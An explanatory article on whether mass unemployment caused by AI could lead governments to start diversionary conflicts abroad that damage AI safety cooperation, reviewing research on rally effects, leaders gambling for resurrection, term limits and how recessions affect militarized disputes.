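# Could job losses from AI push governments into diversionary international conflict?

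## The claim, and the steps it depends on

Diversionary conflict is hostile action abroad that a government starts or escalates for its effect on politics at home. Since the second half of the twentieth century, political scientists have tested whether governments do this, mostly by checking whether leaders who faced recessions, unrest or falling popularity used force abroad more often than other leaders did. Their results are still mixed. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that if AI puts a great many people out of work, governments in trouble may pick quarrels with other countries, and that these quarrels may then damage AI safety cooperation. Such cooperation is joint work between governments to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, from shared science and testing to binding limits.

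In a hypothetical case, companies in a large industrial country replace clerks, programmers and call-center staff with AI, and unemployment climbs from 5% to 12% in two years. The governing party is fifteen points behind in the polls with an election a year away. The president starts telling crowds that a foreign rival has taken the country's jobs, puts tariffs on the rival's goods, and then sends warships through a strait that both countries claim. The rival responds by pulling its experts out of a joint program for testing dangerous AI systems. How likely is something like this to happen?

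### What makes a quarrel diversionary

A foreign quarrel is diversionary only if three conditions hold: trouble at home threatens the leader's hold on office, the leader acts abroad at least partly for the effect at home, and the leader would have done less without the trouble. Many quarrels that happen during hard times don't meet all three.

The same rise in unemployment might bring down one kind of government and barely threaten another. Elected leaders mostly fear losing the next election, while autocrats worry more about street protests, a split in the ruling party or a coup.

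The condition about motive includes the word "partly" because leaders rarely act for only one reason. A president who sincerely believes that a rival cheats on trade, and who also enjoys the public approval for saying so, still meets the condition. A leader whose popularity jumps after a foreign attack does not, because that leader gained from a conflict without seeking one.

The hardest step to establish is that the leader would otherwise have done less, because nobody can observe what a government would have done in better times. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, when the economy had been in trouble for years and the regime was under pressure over its human rights abuses. People often cite the invasion as a model case of diversionary war, but several scholars dispute that reading. Argentina had claimed the islands since the nineteenth century, so a more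 popular junta might have invaded too.

The same difficulty would arise with AI. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire recommends that the United States regulate AI safety at home, share the economic gains broadly and maximize its lead over China. If a government did all of this during mass unemployment, an outside observer would see trouble at home and pressure on a rival, which looks like diversion. But the government could want that lead for national security reasons unrelated to jobs.

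### The hostility ladder

"Conflict" here covers a range of hostile acts, which can be arranged as a hostility ladder that rises from rhetoric through tariffs and sanctions to threats and shows of force, and then to armed clashes and war. The answer to the question may well differ from rung to rung.

Hostile acts differ in how much they put a leader at risk. A hostile speech carries very little risk, and a tariff costs consumers money that they may not trace back to the government. A war can kill thousands of people and bring the leader down if it goes badly. The acts also differ in how clearly they relate to unemployment. An unemployed worker can see what a tariff has to do with jobs, while the link between jobs and a naval patrol takes more explaining. The other country's likely reply also depends on the act, and war with a nuclear-armed rival is dangerous for everybody.

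Researchers also know more about some rungs than others. Much of the statistical work counts militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Tariffs and sanctions fall outside that definition, so a study finding that recessions do not lead to militarized disputes would leave open whether they lead to trade wars.

A leader who starts a limited confrontation cannot be sure it will stay limited. In the months before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia was going through a wave of strikes while it negotiated with Japan over Manchuria and Korea. Some writers hold that Tsar Nicholas II and his ministers goaded Japan into war as a distraction. But some evidence suggests that the tsar and some of his advisers meant only to threaten war, because they did not believe Japan would dare to fight. Japan did fight, and its victories contributed to the revolution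 that broke out in Russia in 1905.

### Six premises

Laid out in full, the argument from AI to damaged cooperation has six premises:

1. AI causes large job losses.
2. These losses threaten governments.
3. Blame for the losses can be turned abroad.
4. Leaders gain from hostility toward another country.
5. Leaders choose hostility over the other responses open to them.
6. The hostility harms AI safety cooperation.

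The large job losses have not arrived, at least in the United States. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports official figures showing that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs that month, helped by heavy investment in AI. But employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the unemployment rate fell only because some 178,000 people left the labor force. Over the year the labor force shrank by a million. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so AI could push many workers out of the job market without changing the unemployment rate, which is the number politicians watch most closely.

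Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, sort expert views on what comes next into three camps: the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The alarmed expect AI's abilities to keep jumping and companies to adopt it quickly, with competition from companies built around AI speeding up the layoffs. The patient expect limits in the current technology to slow progress, and unreliable output and the difficulty of reorganizing companies to slow adoption. The excited think higher productivity will create many new jobs, especially in work that people want a human to do. McGuire's article cites two studies that count against the patient camp's expectation of slow progress. They found that the abilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. Even so, companies can still be slow to use those models.

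The case that job losses would threaten governments rests partly on speed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that governments designed their safety nets for episodic or sector-specific unemployment, and that these look ill-equipped for losses across many industries at once. Retraining may also fail if AI learns new tasks faster than workers do. McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election, though by McGuire's own account it played no part in 2024 and does not appear in Gallup's latest tracking poll of the problems that matter most to Americans. That would be a very fast change, but it is plausible if layoffs personally affect enough voters. A backlash against AI could still hurt AI companies, or the party that let them grow unchecked, without involving foreigners.

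The argument therefore needs a separate premise about blame. Blame can shift to foreigners in two ways. A leader can deliberately direct it at a foreign group that did little or nothing to cause the harm (scapegoating), or the public can sincerely but mistakenly blame imports for job losses that machines caused (misattribution). In both cases, the foreign culprit has to be more believable than a domestic software company. When the AI software comes from the rival country, this may be easier than it was with other technologies.

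Leaders must also expect to gain from the hostility. The usual mechanism is the rally effect, a short-lived rise in public support for a leader during an international crisis. A leader who expects to lose office anyway may accept poor odds, since failure would leave them little worse off; political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Even with these incentives, a government can respond in other ways. It can pay benefits, create public jobs, tax the companies that profit, or arrest the protesters. Franklin Roosevelt responded to the Depression mainly with relief and reform at home.

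Conflict would not automatically harm AI safety cooperation either. Governments have held talks on nuclear weapons while deeply hostile to each other. There must also be some cooperation to lose. If two governments were never going to agree on anything, a quarrel over tariffs would change little.

### How the probabilities combine

The argument needs all six premises to be true, so it is no more likely to hold than its least likely premise, and usually much less likely. The numbers below are invented only to show the arithmetic. Each is the chance that a step happens in one country over a fixed period, given that every step above it has happened.

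| Step | Tariffs (invented) | Armed clash (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large job losses | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The losses threaten the government | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Blame can be turned abroad | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The leader gains from hostility | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The leader chooses it over other responses | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It harms AI safety cooperation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| All six together | about 0.04 | about 0.01 |

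Every step on the tariff side is at least fairly plausible, but multiplied together they give only 4%. The figure for an armed clash is about 1%, mostly because the leader's chance of choosing one is put at only 0.1. If large job losses were certain, the figure for a clash would rise only to about 2%. If instead the leader's chance of choosing a clash were 0.5, it would rise to nearly 6%. If these numbers are roughly right, evidence about how troubled governments behave matters more than a better forecast of AI.

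This kind of calculation can mislead, usually by giving too low an estimate, because people often forget that the probability of each step should assume all the earlier steps have happened. They instead write down the figure for an ordinary country in an ordinary year. A leader whose country has already lost millions of jobs to AI, and whose voters already blame a foreign rival, is probably more tempted to start a conflict abroad than the average leader in the historical record.

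The risk that at least one government starts a diversionary conflict rises with the number of governments exposed to it. If twenty governments each independently ran the 1% risk, that chance would be about a fifth. The increase matters less for AI safety than this figure suggests, because cooperation on the most advanced systems depends on a few governments, above all those of the United States and China.

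The same damage could also occur without following all these steps. Even with a safe majority, a government might impose tariffs because its ministers honestly think imports destroyed the jobs. That would not be diversionary conflict, but it could harm the talks on AI just as much.

### The RAND assessment

Few researchers have assessed whether AI could lead to war by causing domestic upheaval. The most direct attempt seems to be *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. All four work at RAND, an American policy research organization, which has published a summary of the article.

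Five of their six routes have little to do with unemployment. AI might give a state a military or economic advantage that its leaders see as an opening for aggression, or a rival might attack out of fear that the advantage will grow. AI might let states fight wars with fewer deaths and less money. Military AI might start or escalate a crisis by accident, and AI advisers might give leaders wrong or overly hawkish advice. The sixth route, societal destabilization, is the diversionary one. AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders try to deflect the resulting frustration through aggression abroad.

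The four researchers conclude that such scenarios are unlikely to directly trigger a major war. They argue that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions, human oversight and crisis-management mechanisms further limit the risk.

Some of these reasons count against diversion more than others. Human oversight helps against accidents and bad machine advice, but it does nothing to stop a leader who wants a confrontation. Nuclear deterrence is a strong reason to doubt a diversionary war between the United States and China, but a much weaker one when a troubled government picks a small neighbor. The tendency to manage crises is compatible with diversion through low-level conflict, since a leader seeking higher poll ratings would probably like a crisis that stays manageable. None of the reasons bears much on tariffs,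 sanctions or hostile speeches. The conclusion is about major war, and within these limits it is convincing.

In the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, Alex de Waal, who leads research programs there, grants that the RAND researchers may be right but answers that "a risk higher than zero is cause for alarm." That is a fair point about war between nuclear powers, because even a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention. But it doesn't help decide which of the six routes deserves the most attention, since none of them has a risk of exactly zero.

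De Waal also quotes a sentence central to the RAND argument: "Decisions to start wars are fundamentally about politics, not technology." This is a good reply to the fear that a new weapon will start a war by itself, but a weaker one to the diversionary route, which is political from the start. Unemployed voters and a president about to lose an election are political facts, whatever caused the layoffs, and there is a long record of how governments have behaved in that position.

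## What a leader in trouble could gain from a foreign quarrel

Threatening another country does not bring back lost jobs, but political scientists have proposed four other ways a leader in trouble could gain from a quarrel. It might unite the country, push the job losses out of the news, convince voters that the leader is capable, or give a leader who is about to lose power one last chance to keep it. Writers often call all four "diversion", but they imply different behavior, so researchers can partly tell them apart by looking at when troubled leaders act and whom they choose as opponents.

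### Four mechanisms

The oldest idea is that conflict with outsiders unites a group. Murray's (2017) review of the research that grew out of it, *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, quotes the American sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside." The German sociologist Georg Simmel had linked outside conflict to inner unity a few years earlier. If they were right, voters who were angry at the president as Democrats or as unemployed programmers start to think of themselves as Americans and transfer some of that loyalty to the head of state. In 1956 another sociologist, Lewis Coser, added that people must see the threat as one to the entire group. Otherwise a conflict abroad can divide the country further. Laid-off workers might well feel that a war serves the shareholders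 of the companies that fired them.

A foreign quarrel can distract voters without uniting them. Unemployed voters stay just as angry, but for a few weeks military news dominates coverage, and politicians who want to talk about unemployment benefits struggle to get airtime. Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?* adds that citizens often hold back complaints about matters like health care while soldiers' lives are at risk. Distraction only delays these complaints, which is a serious weakness if unemployment lasts for years.

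A leader might also use a crisis to show competence. Voters cannot easily see whether a leader makes good decisions, so they judge by results, and a success abroad is a visible result. But a leader whose trouble is unemployment needs voters to think better of how he or she manages the economy, and a success abroad may not change their minds about that. Goemans (2008) points out in *Which Way Out?* that Winston Churchill, the Turkish prime minister Bülent Ecevit and George H. W. Bush all lost elections after winning wars, because voters thought them bad at managing the economy.

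Gambling for resurrection originally meant continuing a failing war to avoid losing office. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, start from the fact that leaders know much more than voters about whether a military intervention is wise. Voters therefore have to judge an intervention by how it turns out, and they remove leaders whose wars fail. This discourages reckless wars, but it also means that a leader whose war is going badly will keep fighting when well-informed voters would stop. Later writers applied the idea to leaders who start a conflict because they are in trouble for some other reason. That is a natural extension, but a president with 12% unemployment and no war would have to start a conflict rather than continue one.

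The table sets out what each mechanism implies about a leader's behavior.

| Mechanism | When the leader acts | Against whom | On what scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group cohesion | When the public is divided | A familiar enemy, such as a rival or neighbor | Large enough to seem a threat to everyone |
| Distraction | When bad news at home dominates | Anyone who will fill the headlines | Small, if the press covers it heavily |
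| Showing competence | Before voters or backers next pass judgment | An opponent strong enough to impress people | Large enough for a clear success |
| Gambling for resurrection | When the leader will probably fall anyway | An opponent whose defeat would transform the leader's standing | Large, with outcomes that vary widely |

It is hard to tell from the target whether a leader is trying to show competence or gambling, because both motives favor a strong opponent. The motives differ in timing, since a leader who is comfortably ahead might still want to look competent but has no reason to gamble.

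### The gamble in numbers

Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of keeping office, and a foreign quarrel has a 30% chance of success. Success would raise the leader's chance of staying to 80%, and failure would reduce it to zero. Starting the quarrel therefore gives the leader a 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%, chance of staying. The quarrel will probably fail, but it still more than doubles the leader's chance. A leader who starts with a 60% chance should avoid the same quarrel, because it would lower that chance to 24%.

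Leaders lose by gambling on a quarrel if their chance of staying in office without one is above 24%. To break even, a leader with a 10% chance needs the quarrel to succeed only one time in eight, while a leader with a 60% chance needs it to succeed three times in four. These figures leave out deaths and financial costs, which fall mostly on other people.

Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, get a similar result without relying on the example's large reward for success. In their model, a dispute need not improve the leader's performance on average. Supporters keep a leader whose overall performance meets a threshold, and performance depends partly on luck, which follows a bell curve. A dispute widens that curve. This makes a leader who expects to meet the threshold more likely to fall short, but it helps a leader who expects to fall short, because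 only unusually good luck can save them and a wider curve makes such luck more likely.

In simplified form, the chance of survival is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$ without a dispute and $\Phi(m/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\gamma^2})$ with one. Here $m$ is the margin by which the leader expects to clear the bar (negative for a leader who expects to fall short), $\sigma$ is the ordinary spread of luck, $\gamma$ is the extra spread from the dispute, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. If the dispute doubles the total spread, a leader with a 10% chance of survival rises to about 26%, and one with a 60% chance drops to about 55%. The extra risk now helps only leaders whose chance is below 50%, and it can never lift them past 50%. Disputes usually do some harm as well, which makes them less attractive to every leader.

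In the model, leaders also care about things other than staying in office. A safe leader will start a dispute only if its personal appeal outweighs the added risk of losing power, while a failing leader will start one unless strongly opposed to it. So a leader with a mild taste for confrontation might hold back when secure but start a dispute when failing, which would be diversionary by the earlier definition.

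Valenzuela Correa and Smith illustrate the two possible outcomes with Menachem Begin and Anthony Eden. Begin, Israel's prime minister, ordered an air strike on an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before the 1981 election, and his party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of the runner-up. Almost anything could have decided an election that close, so his victory doesn't show that the strike did. Eden, Britain's prime minister, joined the attempt to retake the Suez Canal in 1956 and resigned after it failed.

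Germany's decision to launch unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a clearer case of leaders accepting a known risk, because they knew it would probably bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey (2008) examine this decision in *Risky but Rational* and argue that leaders seek risk when the likely outcome threatens their hold on office and avoid it when they are safe. Unlike Downs and Rocke, they don't need to assume that leaders are hiding anything from the public. But as in Downs and Rocke's original idea, Germany was already at war, so its leaders were not choosing between a gamble and peace.

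The wider record supports the gamble less well. Valenzuela Correa and Smith used data on 178 countries from 1840 to 2014, and found that nearby elections had no robust effect on disputes in the part covering democracies since 1945. They had expected an ambiguous result, because an election should tempt leaders who are losing and restrain leaders who are winning, and the two effects could cancel out. A proper test needs an estimate of each leader's prospects. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) reports that one attempt, by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans in 2003, found the opposite of what the gamble implies: leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. The few leaders who are almost certain to fall might still take the gamble, since a general trend can hide exceptions at the extreme.

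### What happens to leaders who fall

For many rulers, what happens after they lose office matters more than the loss itself, but the calculation so far has treated every loss alike. In data Goemans collected on how leaders lost power and what became of them, about 8% of those who left by regular means, such as an election, then suffered exile, prison or death. Among those removed by irregular means, such as a coup, 80% did.

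Suppose a leader values keeping office at 10, a quiet retirement at 0, and exile, prison or death at −10. These values are invented. An elected leader with a 10% chance of staying in office and an 8% risk of punishment after leaving can expect about 0.3 by doing nothing. The quarrel from the earlier example is worth about 1.8 if defeat abroad leaves the risk of punishment at 8%. If defeat raises that risk above roughly 30%, the elected leader does better by doing nothing. A ruler who expects a coup, with the same chance of staying but an 80% risk of punishment, can expect −6.2 by doing nothing. This ruler does better by starting the quarrel even if defeat makes punishment certain, because the quarrel is then worth about −5.1.

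Goemans found that international conflict barely changes a leader's risk of losing office by regular means but significantly changes the risk of irregular removal, and concludes that diversion makes sense only for leaders who fear being overthrown. If so, an American president or a German chancellor has much less to gain from a foreign quarrel than a dictator whose army might overthrow him, however many jobs AI destroys.

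War can also help a dictator get rid of people who threaten him, a benefit that opinion polls would not measure. In 1978 the Ugandan economy was collapsing and Idi Amin was losing the army's support. Amin purged his inner circle, and after a suspicious car accident injured the army's commander, the commander's supporters revolted. Survivors fled into Tanzania, Amin sent soldiers after them, and a war began. When Tanzanian troops retook the area Uganda had occupied, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in a place where no Tanzanian forces had been. Their commanders concluded that the dead were mutineers who had been executed and laid out to look like battle casualties.

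### How large the rally is

In democracies, higher approval is the most direct sign that a leader has gained from a foreign quarrel. Researchers have mostly measured this rally effect as the change in an American president's approval rating after an international event, so the figures may not apply to other countries.

Early studies put the gain at 5 to 7 percentage points. They relied on famous episodes, however, and people tend to remember the crises that moved the public. Later researchers started from complete lists of events compiled for other purposes, and the effect shrank. Murray reports three of these studies:

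- Bradley Lian and John Oneal looked at major American military deployments short of combat from 1950 to 1984. The average change in approval was 0 points, and even well-publicized deployments in a crisis added only 2 or 3.
- Oneal and Anna Bryan studied 41 international crises from 1950 to 1985 and found an average gain of 1.4 points.
- William Baker and Oneal used militarized disputes from 1933 to 1992. Disputes during a crisis, when the country was not already at war, brought about 3.5 points on average.

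Baker and Oneal found consistently large rallies only when a president led the country into full-scale war, which happened in 2% of their cases. The attacks of September 11, 2001 also set off a very large rally, but no president would seek such an attack to gain popularity.

Individual cases vary widely around these averages. When North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, Lyndon Johnson's approval rating fell by 7 points. When Cambodia captured the freighter *Mayaguez* in 1975, Gerald Ford's rose by 11, even though the rescue attempt went badly. A leader planning a quarrel cannot know whether it will raise or lower their rating.

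In the hypothetical case from the previous section, the president is fifteen points behind with an election a year away. A gain of 3.5 points would not close that gap, and it would probably fade long before the vote. A naval patrol therefore usually achieves far less than the success in the worked gamble, which lifts a leader from 10% to 80%. A war might achieve that much for a while, but wars are hard to control. Casualties in Iraq reduced George W. Bush's popularity, and his father lost the 1992 election despite a short, popular war the year before. Murray concludes that presidents have little incentive to create crises for political gain.

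That seems right about the average gain, but leaders act on the gain they expect. For years, even political scientists believed that a show of force was worth 5 points or more, and a president's advisers could easily make the same mistake. A small gain can also be enough in a close race like Begin's. These studies also do not estimate what a president gains from a tariff or a hostile speech.

### Patriotism, or silence from the opposition

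Researchers disagree about why rallies happen. One explanation is that people respond to a threat with patriotism, identifying with the nation and its leader, much as Sumner would have expected. The other is that voters hear little criticism of the president at first and conclude that he or she is doing well. At the start of a crisis the president knows far more than anyone else, so opposition politicians keep quiet or offer vague support, and reporters, who mostly cover the debate among officials, have little debate to cover.

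Richard Brody, who developed the second explanation, used the *Pueblo* and *Mayaguez* incidents to argue against the first. The incidents were alike, yet presidential approval moved in opposite directions, so patriotism could not be an automatic reflex. But Suzanne Parker found that Americans' approval of Congress, trust in government and opinion of the economy also rose during the 1991 Gulf War, which silence from the opposition does not easily explain. September 11 produced a similar response on a larger scale.

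Later work mostly combines the two explanations. In a severe crisis, patriotism starts the rally and also silences opposition politicians, who fear how a patriotic public will treat critics. As the threat recedes, they resume their criticism, and their supporters return to their usual views. The combined explanation fits the evidence better than either one alone, because small incidents stir little patriotism, and whether a rally follows them depends mostly on what politicians say.

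Polarization should therefore weaken small rallies most. Baker and Oneal found larger rallies when both parties supported the government's policy. In a polarized country, opposition politicians have less reason to do so, because their voters reward attacks on the president and punish cooperation. If they accuse the president on the first day of inventing a crisis to hide unemployment, early news coverage is critical and there may be no rally. An attack that kills thousands of citizens would probably still unite people for a time.

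Michael Colaresi argues that the public is less likely to rally behind a president who is losing popularity, facing a scandal or nearing an election, because voters then have reason to doubt the president's motive. If he is right, a foreign quarrel helps leaders least when they are in trouble. Lian and Oneal, however, found that presidents were more likely to gain when their popularity was low to begin with, perhaps because they had more lost supporters to win back. Both claims could be true if unpopular presidents gain from crises that others start but not from those they start themselves.

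### Which countries troubled leaders pick on

Leaders who want to unite the public against an enemy would be expected to choose a familiar one, while those who want to prove themselves would be expected to choose a strong opponent. *Diversionary conflict* (Haynes, 2017) tested these predictions against each other, using data on which states started conflicts and on riots, strikes and demonstrations at home.

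The results count against the rally explanation. Governments facing unrest were more likely to target powerful states. They tended to avoid traditional adversaries, and their targets were, if anything, slightly farther away and more geopolitically compatible with them. Haynes concludes that unpopular leaders are mainly trying to prove their competence. However, the study does not separate an ordinary show of competence from a desperate gamble, since either could lead a leader to choose a powerful target.

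Rivals may also be missing because they watch a country's politics closely and avoid giving its government a pretext for conflict when it is in trouble, a practice known as strategic conflict avoidance. A leader who wants a fight with a traditional enemy may therefore not get one. Peace Science Digest, which summarizes Haynes's study, notes that it is unclear whether the avoidance is strategic.

Crisher and Souva (2016), in *Diversion for All?*, find that between 1946 and 2000 domestic problems made weak states more likely to attack strong ones but had little effect on whether strong states attacked weak ones. This weakens the case for one plausible scenario, in which a great power with mass unemployment bullies a small neighbor. It also leaves the United States with few obvious targets, because only China has comparable power.

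### Leaders who cannot run again

If leaders start quarrels to win elections, those barred by term limits from running again should start fewer. Zeigler and colleagues tested this in 48 democracies from 1976 to 2000. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether the democracy started a militarized dispute with the other country.

They found the reverse. Leaders in their final term were more likely to start a dispute, by about 0.6 percentage points. The usual chance for any pair of countries in a year was about 1%, so this was an increase of more than 50%. The evidence was fairly weak in the basic model, where the result was significant only at the 10% level, and firmer in a second model that allowed each pair its own baseline risk. Leaders who can run again are probably more cautious because a conflict that goes badly can lose them the next election.

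Zeigler and colleagues then added recessions to their analysis. A recession raised the chance of starting a dispute by about 0.4 percentage points for leaders who could run again, but made no significant difference for leaders in their last term. This is the pattern we would expect if leaders started disputes to win votes. However, the increase was smaller than the full percentage point that a final term added outside recessions, so leaders seeking re-election in a recession were still not the most belligerent group.

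Zeigler and colleagues acknowledge that final-term leaders may instead be more warlike in general, and that a recession may hold them back because they cannot pay for a war. The study also excludes countries without term limits, which leaves out most parliamentary democracies. President Trump cannot run again in 2028, so a re-election motive could not explain a new quarrel if AI layoffs became severe before then, although a president may also care about the party's next candidate or about a legacy.

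### Other reasons to start a quarrel

Governments in trouble at home can get into conflicts for reasons unrelated to diversion. A government may confront a strong state to gain status, meaning recognition as a great power. Haynes's finding about powerful targets fits this motive as well, but a government that wants status should want it in calm times too, so unrest at home would not by itself make such confrontations more frequent.

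In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects a rival to become stronger and would rather fight now than later, so the timing depends on the balance of power rather than the leader's popularity. AI could make preventive war especially hard to tell from diversion, because the same advances that put people out of work might also convince a government that its rival is about to pull ahead.

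Sometimes the troubled country is the victim. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, after a revolution had thrown Iran's armed forces into disorder. Researchers who counted only whether a country was in a dispute would see trouble at home followed by conflict abroad, and might mistake this for diversion. Valenzuela Correa and Smith, like Zeigler and colleagues, therefore separate the states that start disputes from the states they target. Even then, the motive can be unclear. Amin started the war by sending troops into Tanzania, but he said that Uganda had only wanted to stop exiles from infiltrating it. Some of the mutineers had fled to Tanzania.

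## Whether economic downturns lead governments into armed disputes

If leaders start disputes abroad to escape trouble at home, they should start more of them in recessions than in good times. Political scientists have compared conflict within countries to conflict between countries since the early 1960s, and they still disagree about whether this happens. Murray describes the results as inconsistent and inconclusive. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between governments, and some from how researchers set up the comparison.

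### How the studies work

Most cross-national studies start from a large table in which each row covers one country's behavior toward one other country in one year. The United States and China in 1991 fill two rows, one for a dispute that the United States might start and one for a dispute that China might start. Political scientists call such a row a directed dyad-year, "dyad" being their word for a pair. An invented extract looks like this:

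| Possible initiator | Possible target | Year | Initiator's growth the year before | Did it start a militarized dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Country B | 1991 | 3.1% | No |
| Country B | Country A | 1991 | −1.4% | No |
| Country A | Country B | 1992 | 2.8% | No |
| Country B | Country A | 1992 | −2.0% | Yes |

Researchers often use economic growth from the year before because a dispute can itself damage the economy. They then use a statistical model to estimate how the chance of a dispute changes with growth, holding constant other factors that affect whether countries fight, such as the distance between them, their military strength and their alliances. Some also give each pair of countries its own baseline risk, as Zeigler and colleagues did in one of their models, so that India and Pakistan in bad years are compared with India and Pakistan in good years rather than with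 Norway and Peru.

Other studies count how often a single country's government uses force in each quarter or year. Most research on American presidents works like this. It can use much better data on public opinion, but it cannot show whether other governments behave the same way.

In both designs, the researcher has to decide what counts as trouble and what counts as conflict. Common measures of trouble include slow growth, unemployment, inflation, low approval ratings and riots, which do not always occur together. Conflict might mean any militarized dispute, only disputes in which people die, or a military intervention in another country.

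### From a relative increase to a yearly probability

Many studies report how much a recession multiplies the risk of a dispute, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. Zeigler and colleagues found that, for leaders who could run again, a recession raised the yearly risk of a dispute by 0.4 percentage points, from about 1%. They could accurately have called this a 40% increase, but it means fourteen disputes instead of ten in a thousand yearly observations, or one extra dispute for every 250 observations in recession.

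The calculation is a single multiplication:

$$p_{\text{recession}} = p_{\text{normal}} \times (1 + \text{relative increase}) = 0.01 \times 1.4 = 0.014$$

Many papers give an odds ratio instead, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events the difference is tiny, since an odds ratio of 1.4 also turns 1% into about 1.4%. It is larger for old enemies. If two countries have a 20% chance of a dispute each year, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 gives 0.35, which is a probability of about 26%, while multiplying the probability itself by 1.4 would give 28%.

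A government has many possible opponents, so its total risk of starting a dispute is higher than its risk with any one of them. If it has twenty, each with an independent 1% risk in a normal year, its chance of starting at least one dispute that year is about 18%, rising to about 25% in a recession. But if one year in seven is a recession, the extra risk accounts for only about 5% of all the disputes the government starts.

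The same multiplier also adds very different amounts of risk for conflicts of different severity. If the yearly chance of a war between two countries is 1 in 10,000, a 40% increase raises it to 1.4 in 10,000.

### American presidents

The best-known early study, *The President and the Political Use of Force* (1986) by Charles Ostrom and Brian Job, found evidence that presidents use force partly for domestic political reasons. It revived an idea that most other statistical work in the 1980s cast doubt on. Using data from 1949 to 1994, Benjamin Fordham (1998) linked the use of force to differences between Republican and Democratic presidents over economic policy, so the same recession may not give both the same incentive to use force.

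Clifton Morgan and Kenneth Bickers had revised the theory in another way in *Domestic Discontent and the External Use of Force* (1992), arguing that leaders worry most about losing support within the groups that keep them in power, and that diversion should usually stop short of war. They tested this on the United States from 1953 to 1976, measuring support for the president among members of the president's party, and found strong evidence for it. If they are right, the number of people out of work matters less than which side they vote for, and a president would be more tempted to use force abroad if job losses hit the president's own supporters than if they hit only the other side's voters.

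These studies did not settle the matter. *The Dividends of Diversion* (2009) cites ten articles that find diversion by American, British or Israeli leaders, and five that challenge the claim for American presidents. This count is weak evidence for diversion because journals have usually been more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that don't. Some of the critics' objections are technical. Sara Mitchell and Will Moore (2002), for example, examined how the results depend on the way researchers add up uses of force over time and on which events the data leave out.

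*Diversionary temptations* (2003), a doctoral thesis at MIT, suggests why studies of the same presidents could disagree. It found that uses of force became slightly more common during recessions but less common when a president's approval was low for reasons other than the economy. A study that measured domestic trouble by approval ratings alone would combine these two effects, which could cancel out. The thesis also found that presidents were less active abroad around elections and used force less often, which fits the caution that Zeigler and colleagues saw in leaders who could run again.

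The paper attributes the earlier negative results to presidents having little incentive to use force as a diversion, because the gains are small, presidents have other tools, and the public discounts the gains just when a president needs them. It makes an exception for economic slowdowns, when it argues force would be attractive. This is one of the more worrying findings about the United States, since AI job loss would be an economic problem first. But the effect was slight, and the finding concerns recessions, which AI job loss may not resemble.

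### Democracies and autocracies

Researchers disagree even more about which kinds of government use force abroad to distract from problems at home. *The Dividends of Diversion* covers foreign military interventions by 140 countries from 1950 to 1996 and finds that mature democracies were more prone to use such diversionary force than non-democracies. It also estimates how interventions affected domestic unrest and the economy, and finds that mature democracies were more likely to benefit. The pattern varied among types of presidential and parliamentary democracy.

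John Oneal and Jaroslav Tir (2006) came to a similar view with data from 1921 to 2001. They found that slow growth made democracies, but not autocracies, more likely to start conflicts. Christopher Gelpi and Graeme Davies also found more diversion by democracies. Ross Miller found the opposite, as did Andrew Enterline and Kristian Gleditsch. Birger Heldt studied territorial disputes between 1950 and 1990 and found that the type of government made no difference to how countries responded to economic hardship.

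A more recent study, *Economic slowdowns and international conflict* (2024), uses directed pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010 and finds that states were more likely to start military conflicts when their growth was slowing. It argues that a troubled government will prefer to target a junior trade partner, which depends too much on the relationship to retaliate harshly. The data supported this when the attacker was an autocracy and the target a democracy. Political unrest, unlike slowing growth, did not make governments more likely to target a junior partner.

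This seems to contradict Oneal and Tir, who found no effect of slow growth on autocracies, but slow growth is different from slowing growth. A country that grows at 1% every year is not slowing, while one that drops from 10% to 5% is slowing sharply but still growing faster than almost every other country. Citizens used to rapid improvement may be angrier in the second country. Autocracies that base their claim to rule on rising living standards could therefore respond to a slowdown that a study of slow growth would miss.

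Applied to China, the 2024 result would suggest that its likely targets are smaller democracies that trade heavily with it, not the United States. The type of target therefore matters as much for AI safety cooperation as the overall risk of conflict. A dispute with one of these countries might still indirectly harm China's talks with Washington, especially if that country were an American ally.

Several other differences between the studies could explain their disagreement. Autocrats can use the police to suppress protests but not to end a recession, so a study that measures domestic trouble by riots may find less diversion among them than one that measures it by growth. A military intervention is also a bigger step than a militarized dispute, which can be just a threat, and stronger countries, many of them mature democracies, can intervene more often. Studies that group all democracies together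 combine long-established ones with new, unstable ones, whose leaders may fear a coup as much as an election.

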